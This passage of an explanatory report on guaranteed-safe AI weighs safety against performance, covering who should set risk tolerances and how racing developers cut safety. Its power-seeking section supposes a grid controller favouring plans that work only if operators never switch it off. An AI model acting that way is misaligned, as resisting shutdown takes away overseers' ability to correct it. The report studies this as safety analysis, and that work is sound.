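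which is positive exactly when the agent passes both tests. They report that hard constraints often degrade performance, but that their method was more successful, safer and faster than Lagrangian baselines across a range of simulated tasks, with little or no tuning. In one of these, an F-16 had to fly into a target airspace and not crash afterwards. Part of the performance that safety appears to cost may therefore be due to the training method.

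The tests are satisficing, but the training still aims to increase the smaller of the two margins after both have become positive. Sharpless and colleagues also assume that each action has one definite result, so their safety threshold acts as a rule, with no probability δ attached.

### Satisficers that seek power

Even a controller with ample slack could meet its bar in a dangerous way. MIRI's announcement raises the objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its work, because maximizing is a very effective way to satisfice. It suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

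*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a more general problem. It studies agents that pick at random among all the outcomes whose utility meets a threshold. In its example, Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him, or escape and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows what a satisficing Pac-Man does across the six possible orders as the bar rises.

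| Bar | Outcomes that pass | What happens across the six orders | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all three | two-in-three chance of survival in all six | 2/3 |
| 3 | two | certain survival in two, even odds in four | 2/3 |
| 8 | one | certain survival in four, certain death in two | 2/3 |

With the performance bar at 8, the satisficer is a maximizer. Lowering the bar makes its behaviour less certain but doesn't change the average. This is because Pac-Man must stay alive in two of the three outcomes, and the agent has no other reason to treat the three outcomes differently.

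Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, meaning that swapping outcomes can map the smaller set onto n separate parts of the larger one. Any utility function's values can be shuffled among the outcomes. The shuffles that make a satisficer more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller one by at least n to 1. This is true for every threshold, and similar results hold for maximizers, minimizers and agents that choose the best of a few random options. Staying in operation and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes within reach, so agents of all these types tend to do both.

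Suppose 1,000 plans for a grid controller meet the cost bar, but 990 of them work only if the operators never switch the controller off. A satisficer that picked a plan at random would have a 99 percent chance of choosing one of those 990. Relaxing the bar would help only if it let in enough plans that don't depend on the controller staying on.

The theorem counts possible goals, but developers don't choose among them at random. Someone who asks for cheap and stable electricity may be asking for one of the exceptions. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. An incentive to stay switched on can also be harmless, as in their example of a robot that makes maps. A guaranteed-safe controller's safety specification could also require it to accept shutdown and could limit the resources it acquires. The verifier would then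 reject the 990 plans if the world model represented shutdown correctly.

A well-chosen base distribution also gives some protection. The proof for quantilizers assumes that every option is equally likely under the base distribution, but a base of ordinary engineers' policies would contain very few that resist shutdown. If 1 in 100,000 did, the quantilizer bound would limit the chance of selecting one to about 0.006 percent at a bar of 110 and 0.74 percent at a bar of 130.

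More capable agents have more slack and more ways to misuse it. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the second point with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which far more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of that room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. A better explorer such as Go-Explore can reach the rest of the game, and most reward functions would give it a reason to go there. A similar improvement in a grid controller would raise V*(δ) and, if the bar stayed fixed, widen the slack. But it might also let the controller carry out plans for keeping control that a weaker one could not.

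## Who chooses the numbers

A trade-off curve shows how much performance is lost at each level of safety, but someone has to pick a point on it. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to make that choice, ideally through "collective deliberation". They argue that guaranteed-safe AI would make this easier, because developers would have to state their assumptions, and regulators and the public could reject any they found unacceptable. Other safety-critical industries already work this way. Outsiders can't have the same say over an AI system whose makers specify, train and test it in secret.

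The British grid supports part of this argument, since Ofgem sent NESO's first proposal back. Most households could form a view on whether a serious frequency fall once in 23 years is acceptable, so the public can challenge that tolerance. But few could judge the estimates of simultaneous failures behind the figure, so the public mostly has to rely on experts to challenge the model.

In her 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann calls for proofs that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. A company could then show that its controller meets a public tolerance while keeping parts of the world model private. Regulators would know that the proof was valid, but they would have less chance to dispute its assumptions.

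### ARIA's work on deliberation

In its 2024 call for social research, ARIA sought work on how people could deliberate about "safety specifications, acceptable risk thresholds or success conditions". It also sought bargaining methods for people with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances, and rules that would make AI organisations take account of the harm they might do to others. ARIA offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months, starting in March 2025, and set aside another £1 million for later research on the technology's effects on society.

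ARIA funded six teams, and two work directly on how to choose the numbers. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberation. The other four study AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information.

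The AI & Democracy Foundation designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. It is also looking for ways to build democratic accountability into AI companies. A citizens' panel can recommend a tolerance, but the recommendation is binding only if a law or a company's own rules make it so. *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026) collects examples of such processes from around the world, with the legal clauses that set them up or make them binding.

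Ammann's thesis restates the aim of this work as writing specifications that reflect something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Unlike a vote or a survey, this standard allows for people who would change their minds after seeing the cost, as some respondents in the driverless-car survey might have. But it also makes it easier for officials to claim that the public would agree with them if it thought harder, so they would need evidence from people who have actually deliberated.

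### From many answers to one number

People may still disagree after deliberating. Suppose five people would accept a national blackout once in 100, 200, 400, 1,000 and 10,000 years respectively. The average is 2,340 years, but the most cautious person could raise it to 20,340 by asking for 100,000. The median stays at 400, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating. The median also wins a head-to-head vote against any other option, by a standard result in voting theory, if each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

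Not everyone's preferences are like that. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants low bills | loose | medium | strict |
| Wants a balance | medium | strict | loose |
| Thinks half-measures waste money | strict | loose | medium |

If two-thirds of voters prefer a loose limit to a medium one, two-thirds prefer medium to strict, and two-thirds prefer strict to loose, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) describes such cycles as a danger of combining people's views naively, and argues that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has tools for preventing them.

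The median also ignores how much each person has at stake. A blackout is an inconvenience to most people but could kill someone who uses a ventilator at home. Members of Brill's project have looked for rules that protect such minorities. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, treat the problem as one of consent. Their rules exclude options that society shouldn't accept and leave the final choice among the rest to someone else. Under the rule they favour, a group can block an option that all its members reject if

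group size ÷ number of people who approve the option > 1 − share of options the whole group prefers to it.

Suppose there are ten possible tolerances and 100 voters. Eighty voters approve all ten, while 20 people with medical equipment at home reject the loosest few and always prefer a stricter one. For the loosest tolerance, the left side is 20/80, or 0.25. The right side is 0.1 because the 20 prefer the other nine options, so they can block that tolerance. They can also block the second loosest, where the right side is 0.2, but not the third loosest, where the right side is 0.3. A simple majority vote would approve all ten.

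This protection depends on who writes the list of options. If an official added ten even looser tolerances that nobody approved, the minority group would prefer only nine of the 20 options to the original loosest one. The right side would rise to 0.55, and the group could no longer block that option, even though no one's opinion had changed.

Dong and colleagues compared their rules on data that included elections, answers from AI models to ethical prompts, and a survey about who should receive donated kidneys. Majority approval let through an option that a minority had a strong claim to block in 50 of 319 sets of AI answers and 37 of 60 kidney cases, while their preferred rule never did. None of the data concerned risk tolerances, and they assumed that voters are truthful. They also say that the right level of public support depends on the application, and might be 90 percent in some settings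 and 40 percent in others. Someone would therefore have to set that level before voters could choose δ.

Another approach doesn't ask anyone for a number. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) assume that stakeholders can say only whether they accept a particular proposal. Each proposal is a lottery over versions of an AI system, such as sending 90 percent of requests to one version and 10 percent to a safer one. Their algorithm finds a stakeholder's limit by varying the mixture until that person's answer changes. It then either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. If none exists, they recommend changing the options, for example by adding safeguards.

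Requiring unanimity gives every stakeholder a veto, so it matters a great deal who counts as a stakeholder. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, raised this problem with an earlier plan of Dalrymple's, in which a "bargaining solver" would choose a policy after calculating how much each stakeholder gained from each option. They asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, who would represent them, and how much weight each would get. Social choice theory can combine a group's answers only after someone has decided who belongs to the group.

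### Who decides at present

For the most capable general-purpose AI models, developers largely choose their own thresholds. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, sets no maximum probability of harm. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable.

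California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, whereas HSE does set one for industrial accidents with 50 or more deaths.

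California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company with a lenient framework has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it left courts to decide what probability was unreasonable.

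Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for driverless vehicles. Under the Act, the principles must aim for these vehicles to reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make British roads safer overall. Ministers have to consult industry, road users and safety groups, and Parliament can reject the statement. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

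The Act gives no accident rate, and its two aims can require different ones. Suppose average drivers cause a serious injury every 10 million miles and careful, competent drivers cause one every 20 million. A driverless fleet that caused one every 15 million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would be less safe than careful, competent ones. Someone will have to decide which drivers count as careful and competent, and how to measure their record. Still, the Act limits the choice of rate much more than the AI laws do, because it names a benchmark that the manufacturer doesn't control.

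### Competing claims to decide

Developers know their own systems best, and they can tighten a threshold within days of finding a new danger, whereas legislation can take years. But knowing how a controller works isn't enough to decide how much risk other people should have to bear. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that technical expertise alone can't prevent the harms of AI, because they come from organisations and social conditions as well as technology. It also warns that leaving the decision to technologists would strengthen the industry's existing hold over public institutions.

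Developers also have a financial interest in how the thresholds are set. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has not agreed on risk tolerances for AI, the technology's promoters have been able to invoke an arms race instead and lower the thresholds. According to the paper, developers then use the language of verification to give "a veneer of safety". A proof would be harder to fake than a vague assurance, but even a valid proof can show only that a controller meets a tolerance that is far too loose.

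Regulators have a stronger claim to authority, since they answer to elected governments and usually have to give reasons that others can challenge. Their main weakness is depending on companies for information. A regulator that rules on a company's model and recommendation, as Ofgem did with NESO's, can stop a bad proposal but may never see a better one. Regulators can also be too strict, because the public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for benefits it never received.

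The people exposed to a risk have the most direct claim to choose the numbers, because they would suffer the harm. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that many current AI systems ignore democratic input or have no way to receive it. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a trade-off between how deeply people are consulted and how many can take part. A panel of 100 people could spend several weekends learning how a blackout forecast works, but the other 68 million people in the country would not take part. A referendum could include them all, but most would vote with little understanding of the forecast.

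Insurers would lose money if they accepted too much risk and lose customers if they accepted too little, so they have a reason to get the number right. However, they care only about the losses they would have to pay for. In the earlier blackout example, an insurer liable for all the harm would want no more than one blackout in 400 years, the same limit that cost–benefit analysis gave. If its liability stopped at £1 billion, halving the present frequency would save it only £5 million a year, half the cost of the improvement, and it would have no financial reason to ask for any improvement.

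These claims concern different parts of the decision, so no one group needs to make all of it. A panel or parliament could decide how often the public should have to tolerate a national blackout. A regulator could convert that frequency into a limit for each controller, allowing for the number of copies and the faults they share. Developers would then propose a world model and an error rate ε for outside experts to challenge. This would let the people who would suffer the harm decide how much is acceptable, without asking them to check the engineering.

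### Who sets the performance bar

One seemingly natural arrangement is for public authorities to set the violation tolerance δ and for buyers to set the performance bar t. Driverless cars in Britain broadly fit this pattern. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with safety and legality, while customers can choose between cars on price, comfort and journey time.

ARIA's programme has moved towards the same division. Its 2024 call listed "success conditions", which could have covered performance, among the subjects for public deliberation. Ammann's thesis mentions acceptable risks, safety specifications and trade-offs between competing preferences, but not success conditions, and under it users would judge the finished systems. Dalrymple had already brought forward the funding for applications teams in the original thesis so that they could help shape requirements sooner. According to a summary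 on the grant-listing website Funds for Companies, those teams would study customers' needs and design the tests for controllers' performance.

Buyers don't always set the performance bar, though. Households can't choose their own grid controller, so Ofgem has to weigh the grid's running costs against the risk of failure on their behalf. Medicines regulators require evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe, and Japanese officials set efficiency targets for appliances. Buyers most often set the bar when they can choose a product individually and get most of the benefit themselves.

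The formal framework can also mix the two kinds of decision. The specification for Dalrymple and colleagues' data-centre manager covers private contracts (allocating computing power "according to business agreements"), public law (legal limits on computing), and protection against break-ins. If society deliberated over the whole specification, it would be setting the terms of commercial contracts, but letting the companies write their part would let them set some of what is supposed to be society's standard.

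One party can set the acceptable violation probability and another the performance bar, as long as some system can meet both. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1 percent of risky prompts but refuses 15 percent of harmless requests. The permissive version has rates of 0.9 percent and 3 percent. A safety team will accept harmful replies to at most 0.5 percent of risky prompts, and a customer will accept refusals of at most 10 percent of harmless requests. Neither version meets both limits, but a mix that sends 55 percent of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one does, with rates of 0.46 percent and 9.6 percent.

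A regulator then limits harmful replies to 0.3 percent. The developer must now send at least 75 percent of conversations to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58 percent. The table shows the lowest refusal rate the developer can reach at different safety limits.

| Limit on harmful replies | Smallest share for cautious version | Lowest possible refusal rate | Slack under customer's 10% limit |
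|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.5% | 50% | 9% | 1 point |
| 0.4% | 62.5% | 10.5% | −0.5 points |
| 0.3% | 75% | 12% | −2 points |

The safety team and the customer can each set a number without consulting the other if the limit is 0.5 percent, but at 0.3 percent at least one requirement has to be relaxed.

Teh and Goldberg offer a way to choose a mixture when none satisfies every stakeholder. They measure how far a proposal lies outside each stakeholder's limit and minimize a combined score. Someone has to decide how heavily the score penalizes large violations compared with small ones. If the penalty grows faster than the violation and all three stakeholders have equal weight, the best mixture in this example sends two-thirds of conversations to the cautious version. That mixture gives harmful replies to 0.37 percent of risky prompts and refuses 11 percent of harmless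 requests, which violates both the regulator's limit and the customer's.

That might be a reasonable compromise between two customers, but a legal limit means little if a developer can average it with a buyer's wishes. Teh and Goldberg allow for unequal weights, and they note that counting the stakeholders who reject a proposal suits requirements that are either met or not. Choo and colleagues' advice to change the options seems better here. A new version of the chatbot that better distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones might satisfy everyone.

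Until such a version exists, the outcome depends on who can change the numbers. If the 0.3 percent limit is law, the customer must accept a refusal rate of at least 12 percent or do without the product. If the developer chose the limit, it can loosen it to make the sale. The EU code and California's law mostly let developers set their own limits. The customer sets the performance bar and the developer sets the limit, while other people who might be harmed can read the published framework but have no direct say in either number.

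## What models of competition predict

When a developer sets its own safety limit and its customers set the performance bar, a rival's product can put pressure on both. Most models of this pressure describe a race whose winner takes most of the reward. Their predictions of how much racers would cut safety differ, largely because of different assumptions about what a loser keeps and how much speed a racer gains by taking risks.

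### ARIA's game

Dalrymple put a small model of this kind in an appendix to ARIA's original thesis. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose "safe design" or "mainstream" AI. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. One player wins the race, and the winner's AI either causes an accident or doesn't. Both players get 0 if there is an accident, and a player who wins with mainstream AI and no accident gets 1.

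| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if a safe design wins | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident if mainstream AI wins | 50% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| Chance of winning if both choose the same | 50% |
| What a loser keeps if mainstream AI wins without an accident (β) | 10% of the winner's value |
| What a loser keeps if a safe design wins | 99% of the winner's value |

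Safe design costs its users some value for T years, the time it takes to make superhuman AI safe enough to release fully. During those years it delivers only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would. Later income counts for less, so Dalrymple discounts it by 5.33 percent a year, the US central bank's interest rate when he was writing. Each year's income is therefore multiplied by γ = 1/1.0533 for every year of waiting, and the fraction of mainstream AI's value that safe design retains overall is

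α = (∫₀ᵀ α₀γᵗ dt + ∫ᵀ^∞ γᵗ dt) ÷ ∫₀^∞ γᵗ dt = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ).

γᵀ is the share of total discounted value that arrives after year T. If T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9 percent, then γᵀ = 0.595 and α = 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66 percent. The payoffs follow from the assumptions in the table.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Player's expected value | With α = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.994 × (0.5α + 0.5 × 0.99α) = 0.989α | 0.66 |
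| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99α = 0.475 + 0.049α | 0.51 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.994α = 0.048 + 0.050α | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275 | 0.28 |

With these numbers, each player does better by matching the other. If the rival chooses safe design, safe design yields 0.66 and mainstream AI 0.51. If the rival chooses mainstream AI, safe design yields 0.08 and mainstream AI 0.28. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), one where both players choose safe design and one where both choose mainstream AI. In either outcome, a player who switches alone does worse.

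When α is below 0.28, the game is a deadlock, in which both players would rather both choose mainstream AI than both choose safe design. Between 0.28 and 0.51, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain if both chose safe design, but each does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does. Above 0.51, it is a stag hunt.

Dalrymple placed three points on a chart of this game. The chart's description puts the boundaries at about 26 and 50 percent "economic competitiveness", which fits α much better than α₀, the quantity the axis is supposed to show. The next table gives the calculated α for each point and how sure a player would have to be that its rival will choose safe design in order to choose it too.

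| Point | T | α₀ | α | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | deadlock | |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 0.54 | stag hunt | 87% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | stag hunt | 57% |

Dalrymple hoped to change what the players believed, so the middle row matters most. Even if the programme had succeeded, a player who was 80 percent sure that its rival had good intentions would still have chosen mainstream AI.

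### How good a safe design has to be

Dalrymple's conditions for cooperation were that the wait last less than 15 years and that a safe design deliver more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value during it. At exactly 15 years and 5 percent, α is 0.49, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. To change that, a safe design that delivered 5 percent would need to end the wait within about 14 years.

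| Length of the wait | Smallest α₀ that gives a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% |
| 13 years | 0% |
| 15 years | 9% |
| 20 years | 23% |
| 30 years | 37% |

If the wait is 13 years or less, cooperation would be a stable outcome even if safe AI earned nothing in the meantime. The length of the wait therefore matters more in this game than how well safe AI performs. But this result requires patient players. A company that discounted future income at 10 percent a year would put α at 0.49 in Dalrymple's ten-year example and would face a prisoner's dilemma.

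The players also have to believe that mainstream AI is very dangerous. Dalrymple chose the 50 percent chance of an accident as the least confident assumption available, rather than estimating it from evidence. With α at 0.66, a player who put the chance below 34 percent would face a prisoner's dilemma, and one who put it above 93 percent would choose safe design whatever the rival did. Two companies could therefore agree on every other number in the model and still disagree about which game they were playing. Dalrymple's own sensitivity test shows the same sequence of games at a discount rate of 1 percent, but there the prisoner's dilemma ends when the chance of an accident reaches about 9 percent.

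*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks, that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters because a prisoner's dilemma treats the rival's choice as fixed. If α is 0.40 and a player expects its rival to copy its choice, the player compares a payoff of 0.40 when both choose safe design with 0.28 when both choose mainstream design, and so prefers safe design. This reasoning holds only if the rival can see the choice in time to copy it.

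In ARIA's game, safe design is a single option with a fixed accident risk and a fixed value, so no player can loosen the violation tolerance δ slightly to gain speed, and no buyer can raise the performance bar t. If players could choose δ, and one could be certain of beating a safe rival by accepting more risk in its own design, the amount of extra risk it would accept would depend on what losers keep.

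| Loser's share of the winner's value | Highest accident risk worth taking to win for certain |
|---|---|
| 99% (Dalrymple's assumption) | 1.1% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 45% |

Dalrymple assumed that safe designs would be "multilateralist", with the benefits shared almost equally, which keeps the tolerance near 0.6 percent. If two companies sold rival guaranteed-safe controllers and the better seller took most of the market, their situation would be much closer to the bottom of the table.

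### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so 1 − s corresponds to δ, the acceptable violation probability. Each team's performance bar is relative, since it has to beat the highest score among its rivals.

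A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is xse/μ. The cost is an extra chance x of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, or x/2. The two balance at

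s = μ/(2e),

or at full safety if μ is at least 2e. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams settle at a 50 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the other. If two teams start at full safety and take turns choosing their best reply, s falls from 100 percent to 82, 70, 62, 57 and 54, and continues toward 50. It falls to zero only as μ approaches zero, when capability hardly matters and the outcome depends on which team takes fewer precautions.

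The teams may know more than this. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the other. At that level, the weaker team could overtake it only by taking more risk than winning is worth. These rules give the following chances of disaster.

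| μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk falls when skill matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. In this model, teams are always safest with no information, because a weak team that learns its position knows it needs to gamble, and a leader may learn that its rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams that know nothing and 60 percent for five. But if teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large, extra teams can reduce the risk, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

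The result about information depends on a rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) mentions a later model in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk. The exception is an intensely rivalrous race in which a team can almost guarantee a win by cutting corners, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Their model also limits each team to a single choice and leaves out buyers. Including customers who refuse to buy from a reckless winner would change the model completely.

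### When safer technology leads to more performance

If AI becomes easier to make safe, developers can keep the same performance and have fewer accidents, or raise performance and keep the same accident rate. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this choice. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains the second response as risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their safety benefit despite risk compensation, but in a race, competition can eliminate the benefit of safer AI entirely.

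In a simple example, two firms compete, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. A firm that wins causes a disaster with a probability equal to its performance divided by 300, and a firm gets nothing if it loses or causes a disaster. When the firms perform equally, a firm that raises its performance by 1 percent increases its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent. Both firms stop raising performance when the added risk of disaster cancels out this gain, which happens at a performance of 100 and a disaster risk of one in three.

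Then a breakthrough halves the risk at any given level of performance, to performance divided by 600. Both firms raise their performance to 200, which brings the risk back to one in three. The buyers get a better product, but δ is unchanged.

A limit on performance would change this. If no firm can get beyond 150 points, the breakthrough lowers the risk to 25 percent, and another of the same size lowers it to 12.5 percent. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because they are then already pushing performance to the limit. When companies still keep performance below the limit, only large safety improvements are certain to help. Keeping voltage within its allowed range is a task with such a limit, but trading electricity for profit isn't.

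Safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a country has a cautious version of a weapon with a 2 percent chance of disaster and a more powerful version with a 20 percent chance, and it uses the cautious one. If research halves the powerful version's risk to 10 percent and the country decides that this is now worth taking, its risk rises from 2 to 10 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that such risk compensation can weaken or reverse the effect of safety improvements when competitors are not already using the riskiest versions. Modeling Cooperation thinks a full reversal is very unlikely in practice, at least in its own model, where a reversal requires restrictive assumptions.

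The effect depends on developers being free to choose δ. If a regulator in the first example had fixed the risk at 10 percent, the breakthrough would have raised performance from 30 points to 60 without changing the danger. The performance bar could still rise, but developers could not meet it by accepting more risk.

Cheaper computing power has a similarly mixed effect in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

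(computing spent on safety)ᵃ ÷ performanceᶿ,

and performance is proportional to (computing spent on performance)ᵇ. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. For identical firms, cheaper computing reduces safety if θ is greater than a/b and increases it if θ is smaller.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, a firm has a 10 percent chance of disaster, and cheap chips let it double both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, its chance of disaster rises to 11.7 percent. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 8.5 percent. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for products such as self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. θ could be high for guaranteed-safe controllers, since certificates have so far become much harder to find as systems grow. But AI that searches for certificates would make computing used for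 safety more productive. There is much less research on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does.

In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the firm can then be careful without being overtaken. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely by making the race closer. Helping a firm that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, although helping one that is far more safety-conscious usually increases it.

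### Waiting, and falling behind

Developers can also make a system safer by releasing it later. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an AI's value at release is its profit divided by r + λ, where r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes. If both are 5 percent a year and a year's delay would cut λ to 4 percent, then r + λ falls from 10 to 9 percent. Ignoring the income lost during that year, the delay is worthwhile if it lets rivals take less than 10 percent of the firm's later profit. If investors want a 20 percent return, r rises to 20 percent and the threshold falls to 4 percent. Impatience therefore reduces safety in this model, as it did in ARIA's game.

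Stafford and colleagues model a race in which players can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky version only if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses a risky version while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one, depending mostly on how much each side fears the other's victory.

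*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster progress can lower the total risk if standing still isn't safe. Suppose an AI has an 8 percent chance of disaster if a company releases it now and 2 percent if it waits ten years, but the world faces a separate 1 percent risk in each year of waiting. The total risk is about 11 percent with the delay and 8 percent without it. The paper itself models how much computing power to move between safety and capability. It builds on a model by Gan of when a developer can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline. Gan's model is one of the few to treat something like δ and t as separate commitments.

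### Races in which players copy success

The models so far assume that players calculate their best choice, whereas evolutionary models assume that they copy whoever seems to be doing well. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues introduced an evolutionary model for AI. Players need W steps of development to reach a prize. Each round, safe players give up some payoff and advance one step, while unsafe players give up nothing and advance s steps (s > 1). Unsafe players also run a risk p of a disaster that harms only themselves.

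A simplified case ignores everyday costs and income, leaving only a prize worth B. It assumes that players compare their average earnings per round, and that a slower player gets nothing even if the faster one has a disaster. Two safe players then each earn B/(2W) per round, while two unsafe players each earn (1 − p)sB/(2W). An unsafe player facing a safe one earns (1 − p)sB/W. The outcome depends on the size of p.

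| Risk p | With s = 1.5 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | below 33% | Two unsafe players do better than two safe ones |
| Up to 1 − 1/(2s) | 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Up to 1 − 1/(3s) | 67–78% | Stag hunt, and unsafe play earns more in an even mix of players |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | above 78% | Stag hunt, and safe play earns more in an even mix |

Over a wide range of risks, unsafe behaviour would spread even though both players would gain from safety. The first row depends on counting earnings per round, which rewards speed itself. If players counted only the prize, two safe players would always do better than two unsafe ones. When the prize is far away, each round's share of it is small, so the cost of safety in each round matters more. According to Jensen and colleagues, Han's group later found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both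 reduce risk, but that only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation.

All of these models assume something about how people behave under pressure, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of those assumptions on volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players raced for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

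Volunteers facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, contrary to the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. A separate test of how much people like to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

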